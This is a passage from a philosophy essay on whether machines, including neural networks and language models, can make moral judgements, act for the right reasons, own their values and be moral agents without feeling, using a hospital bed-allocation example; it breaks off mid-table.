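A suitable program must exist for descriptions of limited length. Suppose a hospital describes each case in at most 10,000 characters. There are finitely many such descriptions, so there is a finite table that pairs each with the right verdict, as long as there is a right verdict and the description contains everything it depends on. A program could look up the answer. Nobody could write this table or knows most of what is in it, but that doesn't limit what a computer can do. The argument doesn't extend to cases of unlimited complexity,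 where, as Majors notes, the non-moral description that matches a moral word may be infinitely long. But hospitals and people never deal with descriptions like that.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to McDowell to argue that machines can't make moral judgements. To show that no machine could reach the right verdicts, they would need to show that no program could produce them. McDowell's observations about moral codes support only the claim that no short list of rules captures moral judgement or, at most, that no finite list does.

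### Systems that learn from examples

The difference between moral rules and programs used to matter mostly in theory, because programmers usually had to write down whatever they wanted a machine to do. It now matters in practice because machines can learn what to do. Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles.

The philosopher Guarini trained a small network of this kind. In each case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or lets the other die, and the motives and consequences vary. The network receives each case one phrase at a time, encoded as strings of numbers, which pass through 24 internal units. It should output 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it isn't. In recent simulations, Guarini used 59 cases for training and another 267 for testing.

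During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired answer and slightly changes the strengths of the connections between units to reduce the error. The procedure and the equation for each unit's activity are both rules, but neither contains terms for killing or permission. Guarini didn't specify which cases were alike. The network came to represent some cases as closer together than others as a by-product of learning to classify them.

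A neural network can handle a reason that counts for an action in one case and against it in another, without anyone writing a formula for it. For example, one internal unit might become active when a patient has a good chance of benefit and wants treatment, and another when she has a good chance of benefit but has refused treatment. If the first unit raises the network's output and the second lowers it, the chance of benefit counts in opposite directions in the two cases. Training could produce such units from examples alone.

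However, Guarini doesn't think the actual network supports Dancy's holism. Its behaviour fits *contributory* standards, on which a feature such as killing always counts in the same direction, though by different amounts in different cases. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* likewise tries to use "surveyable" contributory standards, which are limited in length and complexity, to describe what makes cases similar. So people may be able to state some of what a network has learned, even if nobody stated it beforehand.

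Neural networks help Dancy against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because they show that a system can learn from examples and go on to new cases without anyone supplying a principle. But every step a network takes is arithmetic, and a trained network is a finite list of numbers with instructions for combining them. If one learned to judge every case correctly, *no program* would be false. There would also be a pattern in right acts, although perhaps nobody could describe it more briefly than by listing the numbers. A particularist who appeals to networks can still believe that there is no short list of principles, and perhaps no finite list of moral rules, but has to give up the idea that moral judgement is beyond computation.

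The same goes for language models, which are much larger. Their developers may write principles for them, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution, but these principles contain words like "good" and "wise", and how a model applies such words depends on what it has learned from examples.

Anyone who trains such a system still faces the problem of Wittgenstein's pupil. A finite set of examples fits many different patterns, and the system may learn the wrong one. If every patient who refused treatment in the training cases happened to be over 80, a network might learn to give low scores to old patients, and then ignore a refusal from someone aged 30. McDowell thought human pupils mostly go on as their teachers expect because pupils and teachers share a nature and a way of life, neither of which a network trained on a few hospital records shares with them. A language model learns from an enormous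 amount of human writing, which may teach it many of the similarities that people notice, but only experiments can reveal which ones it has learned.

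## Doing the right thing for the right reason

A system could learn to give the right verdict in every case and still reach its verdicts for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Immanuel Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but he doesn't seem to deserve any moral credit for it.

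The *moral worth* of a right act is the credit the agent deserves for doing it. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly imagines two people who give equal amounts to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other on an accountant's advice. They don't deserve the same praise, even though their gifts do the same good. Utilitarians can accept this too. John Stuart Mill thought that a person's motive doesn't affect whether an act is right, but greatly affects what we should think of the person.

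### Two accounts of moral worth

Arpaly thinks the shopkeeper deserves no credit because the features that make his prices fair have nothing to do with why he charges them. His motive is also unreliable, since he would presumably cheat his customers if cheating paid, but in her view that isn't the reason. Suppose honesty were always the most profitable policy. The shopkeeper would then charge fairly without fail, and his fairness would still seem accidental. Similarly, somebody who reads *Lolita* for the scandal is reading a great novel, but its greatness has nothing to do with why he picked it up.

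Arpaly concludes that people deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits (2010) defends a similar account in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. If Q should have the hospital's last bed because Q is more likely to benefit, a doctor who gives Q the bed for that reason deserves credit, even if she never thinks of the act as right.

Other philosophers think the agent should have the act's rightness in mind, or at least care about it. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes this camp as requiring her to do the act *because* it is right. Within the camp, Paulina Sliwa requires that the agent care about doing what is right and know that this act is right, and Zoë Johnson King requires that she do the right thing deliberately.

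Arpaly has a counterexample to the idea that wanting to do right is enough to deserve praise for doing it. Ron would like to kill Tamara but refrains because he thinks it would be wrong. He thinks so only because Tamara is Jewish, as he is, and he sees nothing wrong with killing people who aren't. Ron wants to do the right thing and does it, yet he deserves no praise. Sliwa's version can handle this case because it requires moral knowledge, and a belief based on such a principle hardly counts as moral knowledge.

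The case of Huckleberry Finn is harder for the rival camp. Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is theft and decides to turn him in, but when the chance comes he can't do it. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself over weeks of talking with him, though he has never put this into words. If that is what stops him, he acts for a good moral reason while believing that he is doing wrong.

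In *Praise without Perfection*, Sliwa replies to the first camp with a case of moral advice. Suppose a new doctor can't tell which patient should have the bed, so she asks a wise colleague and does what he recommends. She seems to deserve some credit, but she isn't moved by the features that make the choice right, because she doesn't know what they are. Sliwa argues that if Arpaly's side loosens the notion of a right-making reason to include her, it will also have to credit some wrong acts by unsavoury characters.

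Requiring knowledge has its own problem, though. *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* describes two people who text a moral question to a rabbi. One gets the rabbi's answer, and the other gets the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and guesses correctly. Only the first person gains knowledge, but it would be odd to praise one more than the other for acting on the answer.

An essay on the Blog of the APA (2025) calls the opposition between the two traditions exaggerated, and proposes that people deserve praise both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. This seems sensible, because Huck and the new doctor both deserve credit, and neither tradition easily accounts for both.

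On the first account, a machine could do the right thing for the right reason without having the concept of rightness, as long as it could act on such things as a patient's need. On the second, it would also have to care about acting rightly, or at least try to act rightly.

### Three programs with the same record

Suppose a hospital is comparing three programs for assigning its last bed. In each of 500 past cases, all three picked the same patient.

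- The *medical program* multiplies each patient's urgency by the chance of benefit.
- The *stored-answers program* finds the same four numbers in a list of the 500 cases and prints the answer that a panel of doctors gave.
- The *billing program* picks the patient who will bring in more money.

The billing program has matched the others because one insurer covered all the past patients. That insurer pays the hospital $10,000 per point of urgency if the treatment works, and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected payment is $10,000 × urgency × chance of benefit. For P this is $10,000 × 9 × 0.4 = $36,000, and for Q it is $10,000 × 6 × 0.7 = $42,000. All three programs pick Q.

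Now suppose Q has a different insurer, which pays only $8,000 per point. The expected payment for Q falls to 8,000 × 6 × 0.7 = $33,600, and the billing program switches to P. The others don't switch, because their choices don't depend on insurance.

A different change separates the medical program from the stored-answers program. If Q still has the first insurer but Q's chance of benefit is 0.5 instead of 0.7, Q's medical score is 3.0 and P's is 3.6, so the medical program picks P. The stored-answers program has no answer to print unless these four numbers are on its list.

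| Program | Original case | Q's insurer pays less | Q's chance is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Q | Q | P |
| Stored answers | Q | Q | no answer |
| Billing | Q | P | P |

The billing program is like Kant's shopkeeper, who treats customers fairly because it is good for business. Nobody could discover this from the 500 recorded answers, because the insurer was always the same. A longer table that included different insurers would make this detectable. But no table could distinguish the medical program from one that looks up its answers in a complete list, because the two would differ only in how they produce their answers.

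Even a description of the procedure may not be enough. With only one insurer, the billing program also multiplies urgency by chance of benefit, and its extra factor of 10,000 never changes the ranking. It differs because the 10,000 comes from a record of what the insurer pays and would change if that record did. So we need the most detailed kind of functional description, which includes the causes of inner states.

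Changing a fact and watching the output is a good way to find out what a program responds to, but moral worth may not depend on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a doctor gives Q the bed because Q is more likely to benefit, but would have given it to her own son if he had been a patient. Many people would still credit her for what she did, but would also say that an act deserves no credit if it was right only by accident. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that these intuitions conflict, because saying that someone did right non-accidentally implies something about what they would have done in other circumstances.

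*Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions* (Coates 2021) defends the first account of moral worth by appealing to conditional reasons. We could apply this idea here by counting the fact that Q has not refused, which Dancy would call an enabling condition, as part of what a good doctor responds to. The medical program ignores refusals, so it would have picked Q even if Q had refused. When Q has consented, the program gets the right answer partly by luck, even though it uses medically relevant numbers.

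### What the finer description may still leave out

Even if we added consent and everything else that matters, it wouldn't follow that the medical program gave Q the bed *because* Q was likelier to benefit, in the sense that earns a doctor credit. Arpaly points out that if Huck had spared Jim through some primitive mechanism, like people's tendency to favour animals with big eyes, he wouldn't have been acting for a reason. A program's sensitivity to the number 0.7 might be a mechanism of that kind.

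The number's meaning also depends on where the inputs come from. A hotel could use an exact copy of the medical program to allot its last suite, entering each guest's loyalty rating and the chance that the guest will return. The two programs would be functionally identical from keyboard to screen, but only the medical one would have anything to do with illness, because nurses enter numbers they got by examining patients.

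A functionalist can answer by extending the description beyond the computer to include the nurses and patients. This would distinguish the hospital's program from the hotel's, but most of the sensitivity to patients would then belong to the nurses. A system that examined patients itself, as a doctor does, and noticed when a chart must be wrong would have a much better claim to be responding to the patient and not just to a number. If it also used what it learned to explain, plan and correct itself, the remaining doubt would be whether it cared what happened to Q, and people disagree about whether caring requires feeling.

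### Whether behaviour fixes a rule

Saying that the medical program multiplies assumes there is a fact about which rule it follows. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke questioned whether there are such facts. He imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57, and an operation, "quus", that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit both operations. Kripke asked what makes it true that she meant plus, and that she should now answer 125 rather than 5 when asked for 68 + 57.

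Kripke gave two answers to the objection that a machine could embody the rule because its mechanism determines that it will print 125. First, a real machine is finite and will wear out before it has added more than a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of numbers, so its behaviour fits infinitely many rules. Second, machines break down. If a gear slips and the machine prints 126, we call this a mistake because we know what the designer intended. We can't tell from the machine's behaviour alone whether it added badly or followed a different rule perfectly.

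The bed program has only 14,641 possible inputs, so a tester could try them all. This avoids the problem of infinitely many sums, but not the problem of breakdowns. Suppose the computer always prints P when its chip is above 40°C. We could say that the program multiplies but sometimes fails, or that it perfectly follows the rule "multiply below 40°C, and print P above it".

A functionalist should reply that a machine's internal structure, as well as its behaviour, is evidence of which rule it follows. A machine built for the second rule would have a thermometer and an instruction that used its reading, whereas our machine has a part that multiplies and a chip that heat disrupts. These causal arrangements differ even if they produce the same outputs, just as the medical and billing programs differ inside.

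This deals with many deviant rules, but perhaps not with Kripke's deeper worry. Heat does affect what the chip prints, so calling its effect a disruption seems to require a standard for how the machine *ought* to work. Functionalists usually look for that standard in what the machine's parts normally do, or in what somebody built them to do. The second answer is plausible for the bed program, and it implies that the rule the program follows depends partly on other people's intentions.

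Kripke's argument applies to people as well as machines. Brains, too, are finite and sometimes malfunction, and his original example was a person doing sums. If the argument shows that machines don't really follow rules, then people don't either, unless something besides their physical workings settles what they mean.

### Weapons that kill for no reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that moral judgement can't be codified, which at most rules out lists of moral rules and not every program. The other would apply even to a weapon that never chose a wrong target:

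1. Whoever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take some consideration to count in favour of the act, or at least have it in mind as important to the decision.
3. Machines can't have attitudes of either kind.
4. So there is always a moral objection to letting a machine make the decision.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with examples of bad soldiers. We would be uneasy about sending a racist to fight in a just war if he was glad of the chance to kill people he hated, even if he only shot legitimate targets. We would feel the same about a sociopath to whom moral reasons meant nothing. They accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept that a landmine sophisticated enough to spare civilians would face an objection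 that an ordinary landmine doesn't, but they think we have to weigh that objection against the moral improvement of sparing civilians before reaching an overall verdict.

Arpaly distinguishes ill will, which is responsiveness to sinister reasons such as the prospect of making someone suffer, from a mere lack of good will. The racist soldier is a poor comparison for a machine because he has ill will, and a machine that responds to no reasons has none. The sociopath is a closer comparison, but some of our unease about him is surely fear of what he will do when nobody is watching. Without that fear, it is hard to say what is wrong with the killing itself, as opposed to what is wrong with him. Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices for an unimpressive reason, but nobody concludes that he should stop.

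The third premise is true of the bed program and of the weapons Purves and colleagues had in mind in 2015, which couldn't play chess or hold a conversation. But Purves and colleagues need it to be true of all machines, so they rely on well-known objections to the idea that a machine could have a mind. Functionalists about belief reject those objections, and Semler argues that a system could act for reasons without being conscious.

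In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) offers a counterexample called the Moral Decision Machine. Its designers collect a huge database of human decisions, each with a detailed record of the circumstances. In a new situation, the machine finds a record that matches in all relevant respects and does what the person did. As a hostage negotiator, for example, it would copy a human negotiator from a similar siege, then look for another record if the hostage-taker acted differently from the one in the first. It might be cautious one minute and aggressive the next, but Gudmunsen thinks it would respond to moral reasons about as well as people do, without needing emotions or an evolutionary history.

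This machine is a large version of the stored-answers program and has the same weakness. If the matching record is of Kant's shopkeeper, the machine will copy his fair price, but not because the price is fair, and it would do the same if the record were of an honest shopkeeper. Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds to the same reasons as the person it copies, because moral reasons depend on the empirical facts and the machine responds to those facts. But different people can respond to the same facts for different reasons. Somebody must also decide which facts are relevant when the machine compares two sieges. Gudmunsen would adjust the matching until most people agreed that it captured every morally important difference, so those people would be making much of the moral judgement.

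The example shows that a machine could behave well in unfamiliar situations without anyone giving it moral rules, but not that it would act for the right reasons.

### Whether installed values can be a system's own

Gudmunsen doesn't think the Moral Decision Machine is a moral agent either, because it relies entirely on other people's moral judgement. The philosopher Alison Hills describes a woman, Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a trustworthy friend told her so. Many philosophers see a problem here. Eleanor may not understand *why* eating meat is wrong, and her belief may not express her own character. Gudmunsen draws on the second explanation to conclude that the machine isn't autonomous and so can't be responsible for what it does.

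The new doctor who asked her colleague for advice also relied on someone else, but she chose to ask because she wanted to get it right. The machine defers because its designers built it to. Would the same be true of any values that designers put into a system, even ones it could apply and explain for itself?

Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth is a standard way to test ideas about what makes a person's values her own. Ann is a philosopher who loves working hard. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life. Their dean secretly has scientists alter Beth's mind so that her values match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann does and wholeheartedly approves of it. Many people think that Beth's new values aren't really her own. If they're right, ownership depends on history, and no description of how Beth's mind works *now*, however detailed, could reveal that the values aren't hers.

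Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that designing a machine is like covertly tampering with a person's mind. If I secretly block all your options except various ways of hurting somebody, you may still be responsible for the one you choose, provided you really wanted to do it. But you aren't responsible if I tamper with your mind so that you can't conceive of doing anything else. Courtenage thinks design has a similar effect because it fixes what a machine seeks and how it chooses. Adding randomness wouldn't make the machine responsible, since it didn't decide to rely on chance. Nor would letting it rewrite its own code, because it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design. People design companies too, but Courtenage thinks companies can be responsible because their members bring in values from outside the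 design.

The scientists overrode values that Beth already had, whereas a newly designed system has none to override. For this reason John Martin Fischer, who thinks that manipulating an adult can remove responsibility, denies that shaping somebody from the very beginning removes it. In another of Mele's stories, an all-knowing being called Diana assembles a human zygote so that the resulting person, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Fischer thinks Ernie can be responsible for doing it.

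Gudmunsen disagrees, proposing the principle that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the *causal source* of it, the factor most strongly and reliably connected with it. Diana's action is the causal source of what Ernie does. Ordinary parents' actions usually aren't the causal source of what their children do, because chance and evolution determine a child's genes, and the child's own decisions come to matter more than the parents' influence.

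Gudmunsen argued in 2023 that, by this standard, no existing artificial system was both autonomous and adequately responsive to moral reasons. People can design a system to respond to moral reasons, but then their design is the source of what it does. If they left its values to chance, it would probably not be a coherent agent. Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial agents evolve, so that no designer is the source of their values.

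Suppose that a freak electrical field, rather than the scientists, changes Beth's values in exactly the same way. No other agent is involved, so by Gudmunsen's principle her new values don't make her any less autonomous. Gudmunsen accepts this, but it is hard to believe, because Beth loses just as much either way. It seems more likely that her new values aren't hers because something bypassed her own judgement, whether or not anybody intended it. If that explanation is right, it doesn't apply to a system that had no judgement to bypass.

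The principle is also hard to apply to language models. An engineer who writes the bed program's formula is clearly the source of its rankings. A language model's developers choose its training and may write principles for it, but its answers also depend on text written by millions of other people, and the developers can't predict most of those answers. Gudmunsen calls systems that learn from such data a possible borderline case of deference.

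#### The comparison with upbringing

Parents deliberately give their children values too. If a girl's parents teach her to be fair and she becomes a doctor who allocates beds fairly, we still consider the fairness hers. But Gudmunsen thinks that someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth probably isn't autonomous in much of what they do. Courtenage allows that a machine might be free enough to be responsible if its design is loose enough, and he compares such design to the influence of educators, but he doesn't say how loose it must be.

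His argument about machines that rewrite themselves would prove too much if applied to people. A doctor who reconsiders what her parents taught her about fairness has to use standards she learned from them or from somebody else. If this meant that her conclusions weren't her own, nobody would own any values. She probably differs from the cult member because she has learned from many sources that disagree, and can use some of what she has learned to criticise the rest. A machine could in principle be in the same position.

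A more telling difference is that parents lose control of their children's values. They can't directly adjust how much a grown daughter cares about fairness, whereas an engineer can replace the bed program's formula overnight, and a company can retrain its language model. But whether values belong to a system seems to depend on whether others actually change them, and how often, not just on whether they could. If the dean kept the scientists on call but never used them on Ann, her love of work would still be hers.

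#### Lu's criteria for a morality of AI's own

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes treating an AI as having its own ethics when it has three capacities that work together: working out for itself which moral principles to follow, forming intentions based on those principles, and revising them when it finds that they conflict. Training that rewards some outputs and penalises others doesn't count as this kind of revision, so a bed program that adjusted its weights after each bad outcome wouldn't qualify.

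Lu compares two game-playing machines, Deep Blue and AlphaGo. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people explained its success by its enormous searches and its designers' rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo and its successors, which learned largely by playing, found new Go strategies that professionals then studied and copied, so it became natural to credit them with insight of their own. Lu thinks that if an AI's moral responses were similarly original, and people learned from them, the best explanation might be that it had its own ethics. A perfect mimic could produce the same responses, but Lu replies that scientists don't have to rule out every imaginable mimic before accepting the simplest explanation.

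The comparison with AlphaGo is only partly helpful. AlphaGo discovered new ways to win, but its designers had decided that it should try to win, and anyone can check who won a game of Go. A machine with its own ethics would have to decide for itself what is worth aiming at, and there is no agreed way to score that decision.

Lu also says that current language models don't meet the criteria because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word and can't derive the principles they should follow. This conclusion is premature, because "predicting the next word" describes a model's task, and different inner processes could carry it out, just as different programs could rank the same patients. Since Lu defines the three capacities functionally, we would have to test a model to find out whether it had them.

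Meeting the criteria wouldn't make a system good, and Lu doesn't claim that it would make the system responsible for its acts. Suppose a hospital's AI pointed out that the formula for assigning beds ignored patients' refusals, proposed a principle about consent that nobody had taught it, and applied it consistently in other cases. The staff might well conclude that the AI had reached a moral view of its own. They would have equally good grounds for that conclusion if it had argued just as consistently for ranking patients by what their insurers paid, but they would also have a good reason not to let it assign beds.

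## Whether a moral agent must feel, or have a life of its own

A hospital's AI that had worked out its own principle about consent might still feel nothing when a patient died. Some philosophers conclude that such a system couldn't be a moral agent, because acting morally requires being able to feel. Others object instead that the system has no life of its own, so nothing it decides is really a problem for it.

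### The moral zombie argument

In the philosophy of mind, a *zombie* is an imaginary being that has the same body and behaviour as a human but no phenomenal consciousness. It would pull its hand off a hot stove and shout without feeling pain. Philosophers usually use zombies to ask whether the physical facts about people include all the facts about their minds. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep its promises and sometimes betray its friends, just as humans do, but it would never feel sympathy or guilt. Véliz grants that we can imagine such a being and that it could do a lot of good or harm, but a hurricane can also do harm without being a moral agent. She argues that the idea of a zombie moral agent is incoherent. She thinks algorithms are like moral zombies in some of the decisions they make.

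The argument concerns *sentience*, by which Véliz means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. It goes roughly like this:

1. A moral zombie has never felt any pleasure or pain.
2. A being that has never felt either can't understand what it is to inflict pain.
3. A being without this understanding can't value sparing people pain, or value anything else.
4. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
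5. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, because otherwise it isn't responsible for what it does.
6. So a moral zombie is not a moral agent.

Premise 2 is less demanding than it may sound. Véliz thinks we can understand a kind of pain we have never felt, as long as we have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. People who have never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour.

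Véliz supports premises 3 and 4 by describing how feeling guides people. When we think of hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and may flinch. For a system that felt nothing, a "value" would be an item on a list, perhaps with a number for its importance. Urgency in the bed program fits this description. Véliz also imagines a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. She thinks the person's aching arms aren't a *reason* for the robot, which is only following an instruction. Here she follows David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some passion.

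A functionalist will object that a system that acts exactly like a moral agent is one. Véliz gives two replies. The first is that programmers may never manage to build such a system, because they have to use stand-ins for moral reasons. They might tell a robot not to make people cry, but it is sometimes right to make a child cry by vaccinating her. The second is that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and use them will escape blame.

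Neither reply meets the objection. The first applies to algorithms people might build, but a moral zombie by definition behaves as well as a human, so it would know when to vaccinate a child. The second is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't show that the zombie lacks anything. Véliz's case against the zombie therefore depends on premises 2 to 4.

Véliz finds some evidence in psychopaths, who can be very intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but who feel little remorse or sympathy. Some philosophers deny that they are full moral agents. Psychopaths do feel pain, so Véliz concludes that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. She adds that the psychopaths who tolerate pain best also tend to be the most callous. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problem may be poor self-control.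 Psychopaths differ from other people in several ways at once, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from them.

### Himma on free choice and blame

Himma starts from the ordinary view that a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Someone in an uncontrollable rage because another person injected them with a drug fails the first requirement. The second involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as not harming the innocent, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma argues that each of these capacities presupposes consciousness.

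None of them mentions consciousness, so the argument needs a further step. Himma says rational agents deliberate on reasons, and Semler lists him among the philosophers who think deliberation requires consciousness. If free choice depends on deliberation, then free choice requires consciousness too.

The claim about deliberation is the doubtful part. A doctor who weighs P's danger against Q's prospects is usually aware of doing so. But she may go to bed undecided and wake up with a settled view, and we would still call the choice hers. Himma could answer that what goes on in her sleep counts as deliberation only because she can consciously take up the result. He would then have to explain why it isn't enough for the result to be available to her memory, reasoning and speech, since a machine's conclusions could be available to it in the same way.

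Himma also thinks it makes sense to praise or punish only beings that can feel things like pride and shame. This is plausible for punishment, since it is hard to see how anyone could punish a being that nothing could hurt or disappoint. But Semler points out that an agent might deserve praise even if praise could not make it happy.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that following rules can't produce understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of rules in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the symbols by shape, follows the rules, and passes out other symbols that correctly answer the questions. The people outside think somebody in the room speaks Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word.

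Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his narrow conclusion is that a program can make a computer seem to understand language but can't make it really understand, because the program deals only with the form of symbols, not their meaning. His broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. Searle didn't object to such simulations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares using them to study the mind with using computer models to study the weather.

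In a moral version, the man might receive a question about which of two patients should have the last bed. He passes out the symbol for one of them without knowing that the question was about patients. He has given good moral advice, but he hasn't understood it.

The usual answer, the *systems reply*, is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the book and the symbols. Similarly, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that his brain would now support a second set of beliefs, which he couldn't report in English. That sounds absurd, but so is the idea of a man memorising an entire program of this kind and carrying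 it out by hand, so our intuitions about what would be going on in his head may not be reliable.

The Chinese room shows that good answers aren't enough for understanding, since the book might work like the stored-answers program. The case is less clear if the book's rules reproduce every causal relation among a Chinese speaker's beliefs, memories and plans. Functionalists think a system running such rules would understand Chinese. The man's ignorance doesn't refute them, because they never claimed that he would understand it.

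If Searle is right, even the most detailed description of a program would leave out what understanding requires. But biological processes are natural, so a naturalist about goodness can agree with Searle about machines.

### An agent without consciousness

Semler imagines that philosophers have to help build a robot that is a moral agent, without making it phenomenally conscious. The robot can have *access consciousness*, which means that information in one part of the system is available for reasoning, memory and action elsewhere. Semler argues that the robot could have each of four capacities that moral agency requires.

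A moral agent must be able to act, not just move. On the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to be felt. Someone can take her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, without feeling anything in believing it. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board and feel no longing for it. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler objects that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what we want, and causes are distinct from their effects.

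Semler thinks the robot must also have moral concepts, which takes more than using a moral word correctly now and then. A being that has a concept can combine it freely with others, so if it can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, it can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A being with moral concepts should also be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Semler accepts that a robot that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain. But it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

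Raffaele Rodogno disagrees and compares moral emotions to seeing colours. A blind person with a device that detects the frequency of light could make most of the inferences about red that sighted people make, but Rodogno thinks she would miss those that depend on how red looks. Semler replies that the blind person would still have the concept of red, and could learn how colours affect people's moods.

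The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler divides into three abilities. Suppose that one route home is quicker but would injure a bystander. A responsive agent notices that the quicker route would injure someone, treats this as a reason against taking it, and changes its plans. Semler argues that a robot could do all of this, because people can learn that somebody is in pain by being told, as well as by sympathy. Véliz says that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it *feels* the pull of that reason. But people sometimes act on a reason that doesn't move them emotionally, and sometimes do right by resisting a feeling.

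Finally, a moral agent must understand *why* acts are right or wrong. Semler adopts Alison Hills's account of this understanding as a set of abilities. Somebody who understands why it is wrong to give Q the bed against Q's wishes can follow another person's explanation, put it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar but different case. A man who merely followed a moral rulebook would lack these abilities. Semler thinks they involve reasoning, not feeling, and that the robot could represent another person's feelings without sharing them.

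Even with all this, the robot might lack motivation. Semler replies that if only feelings could motivate people, everyone would ultimately act for the sake of their own feelings, and most philosophers reject that view. People sometimes help others because it is right or because the others need help. A robot could likewise desire that other people be well off. It might have fewer selfish desires than we do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

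This reply is a little hasty, because feelings can move us to act without being what we are aiming at. A doctor's distress at Q's condition may cause her to help, but she wants Q to recover, not just to end her own distress. So someone can think that all motivation depends on feeling without thinking that everyone is selfish. Semler's earlier argument about desire is better. If a desire is a state that works with beliefs to produce action, the robot can have desires about other people, and they can motivate it.

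### The premise in dispute

Véliz and Semler both reject Floridi and Sanders's "mind-less morality", and both think that a moral agent must understand moral reasons and be able to act on them. They also both accept that a being that has never felt pain doesn't know what pain feels like.

According to premise 2, such a being can't understand what it is to inflict pain. If this only means that it doesn't know how the pain feels, Semler can accept the premise and reject premise 3, because the robot could still want people to be free of pain. If it means that the being can't grasp why inflicting pain is wrong, Semler rejects premise 2. Either way, the disagreement is about whether a being must know how some pleasure or pain feels before it can treat another's pain as a reason.

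Semler gives several examples against this claim. A woman who has only been sad in ordinary ways shouldn't assume that she understands depression, so a little similar experience may not help much. People who have never been refugees can still understand why it matters that someone is one. And we know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

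But everyone in these examples has felt *something*, and our concern for the octopus may well depend on knowing from our own experience that pain is bad. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes the claim that such a being is possible partly speculative. Semler therefore asks the other side to explain what feeling a little pain adds to the knowledge that pain is bad.

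Véliz could answer that hurting people is wrong largely because of how it feels to them. Someone who has been in pain knows firsthand what makes it bad. The robot has to take other people's word that pain is bad, as Hills's Eleanor took her friend's word about eating meat, and it would not be able to see for itself why.

This is a good reason to think the robot's understanding would have a gap, but Véliz's conclusion requires more than that. A doctor without children may have to rely on what parents tell her about losing a child, but she can still act for a grieving father's sake. The robot would also have other evidence about pain, such as how much people will give up to avoid it. And it could understand why a promise to P matters, or why it is unfair to favour rich patients, without knowing how anything feels.

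Véliz would reply that a being that feels nothing can't *care* about promises or fairness either. Whether that is true depends on what caring is. If caring is only a disposition to give something weight in thought and action, the robot could care. If it is partly a feeling, the robot couldn't, and Semler would have to show that the disposition alone is enough for acting morally. Neither of them settles this, and the rest of their disagreement seems to depend on it.

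A functional description could include everything that Semler requires, because Semler chose accounts of belief, concepts and understanding that allow this. Whether it could include what Véliz and Himma require depends on what feelings are. If functionalists are right that pain is whatever state plays a certain role, a complete functional duplicate of a doctor would feel what she feels, and there could be no functional moral zombies. If they are wrong, a description could cover everything the duplicate did and leave out whether it felt anything. So someone who accepts Véliz's argument in full could still think that a machine might be a moral agent. Véliz allows that robots might one day have values of their own, but only if they were sentient, which she thinks may require a body.

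### Companies and their conscious members

We already hold companies responsible, though they don't seem to feel anything. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (who also defends moral functionalism) argue that groups can be agents in their own right, partly because a group's decisions can differ from its members' opinions.

Suppose a hospital's three board members are deciding whether to buy the bed program. They agree to buy it if a majority thinks it is safe and a majority thinks it is fair.

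| Board member | Safe? | Fair? | Would buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cho | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

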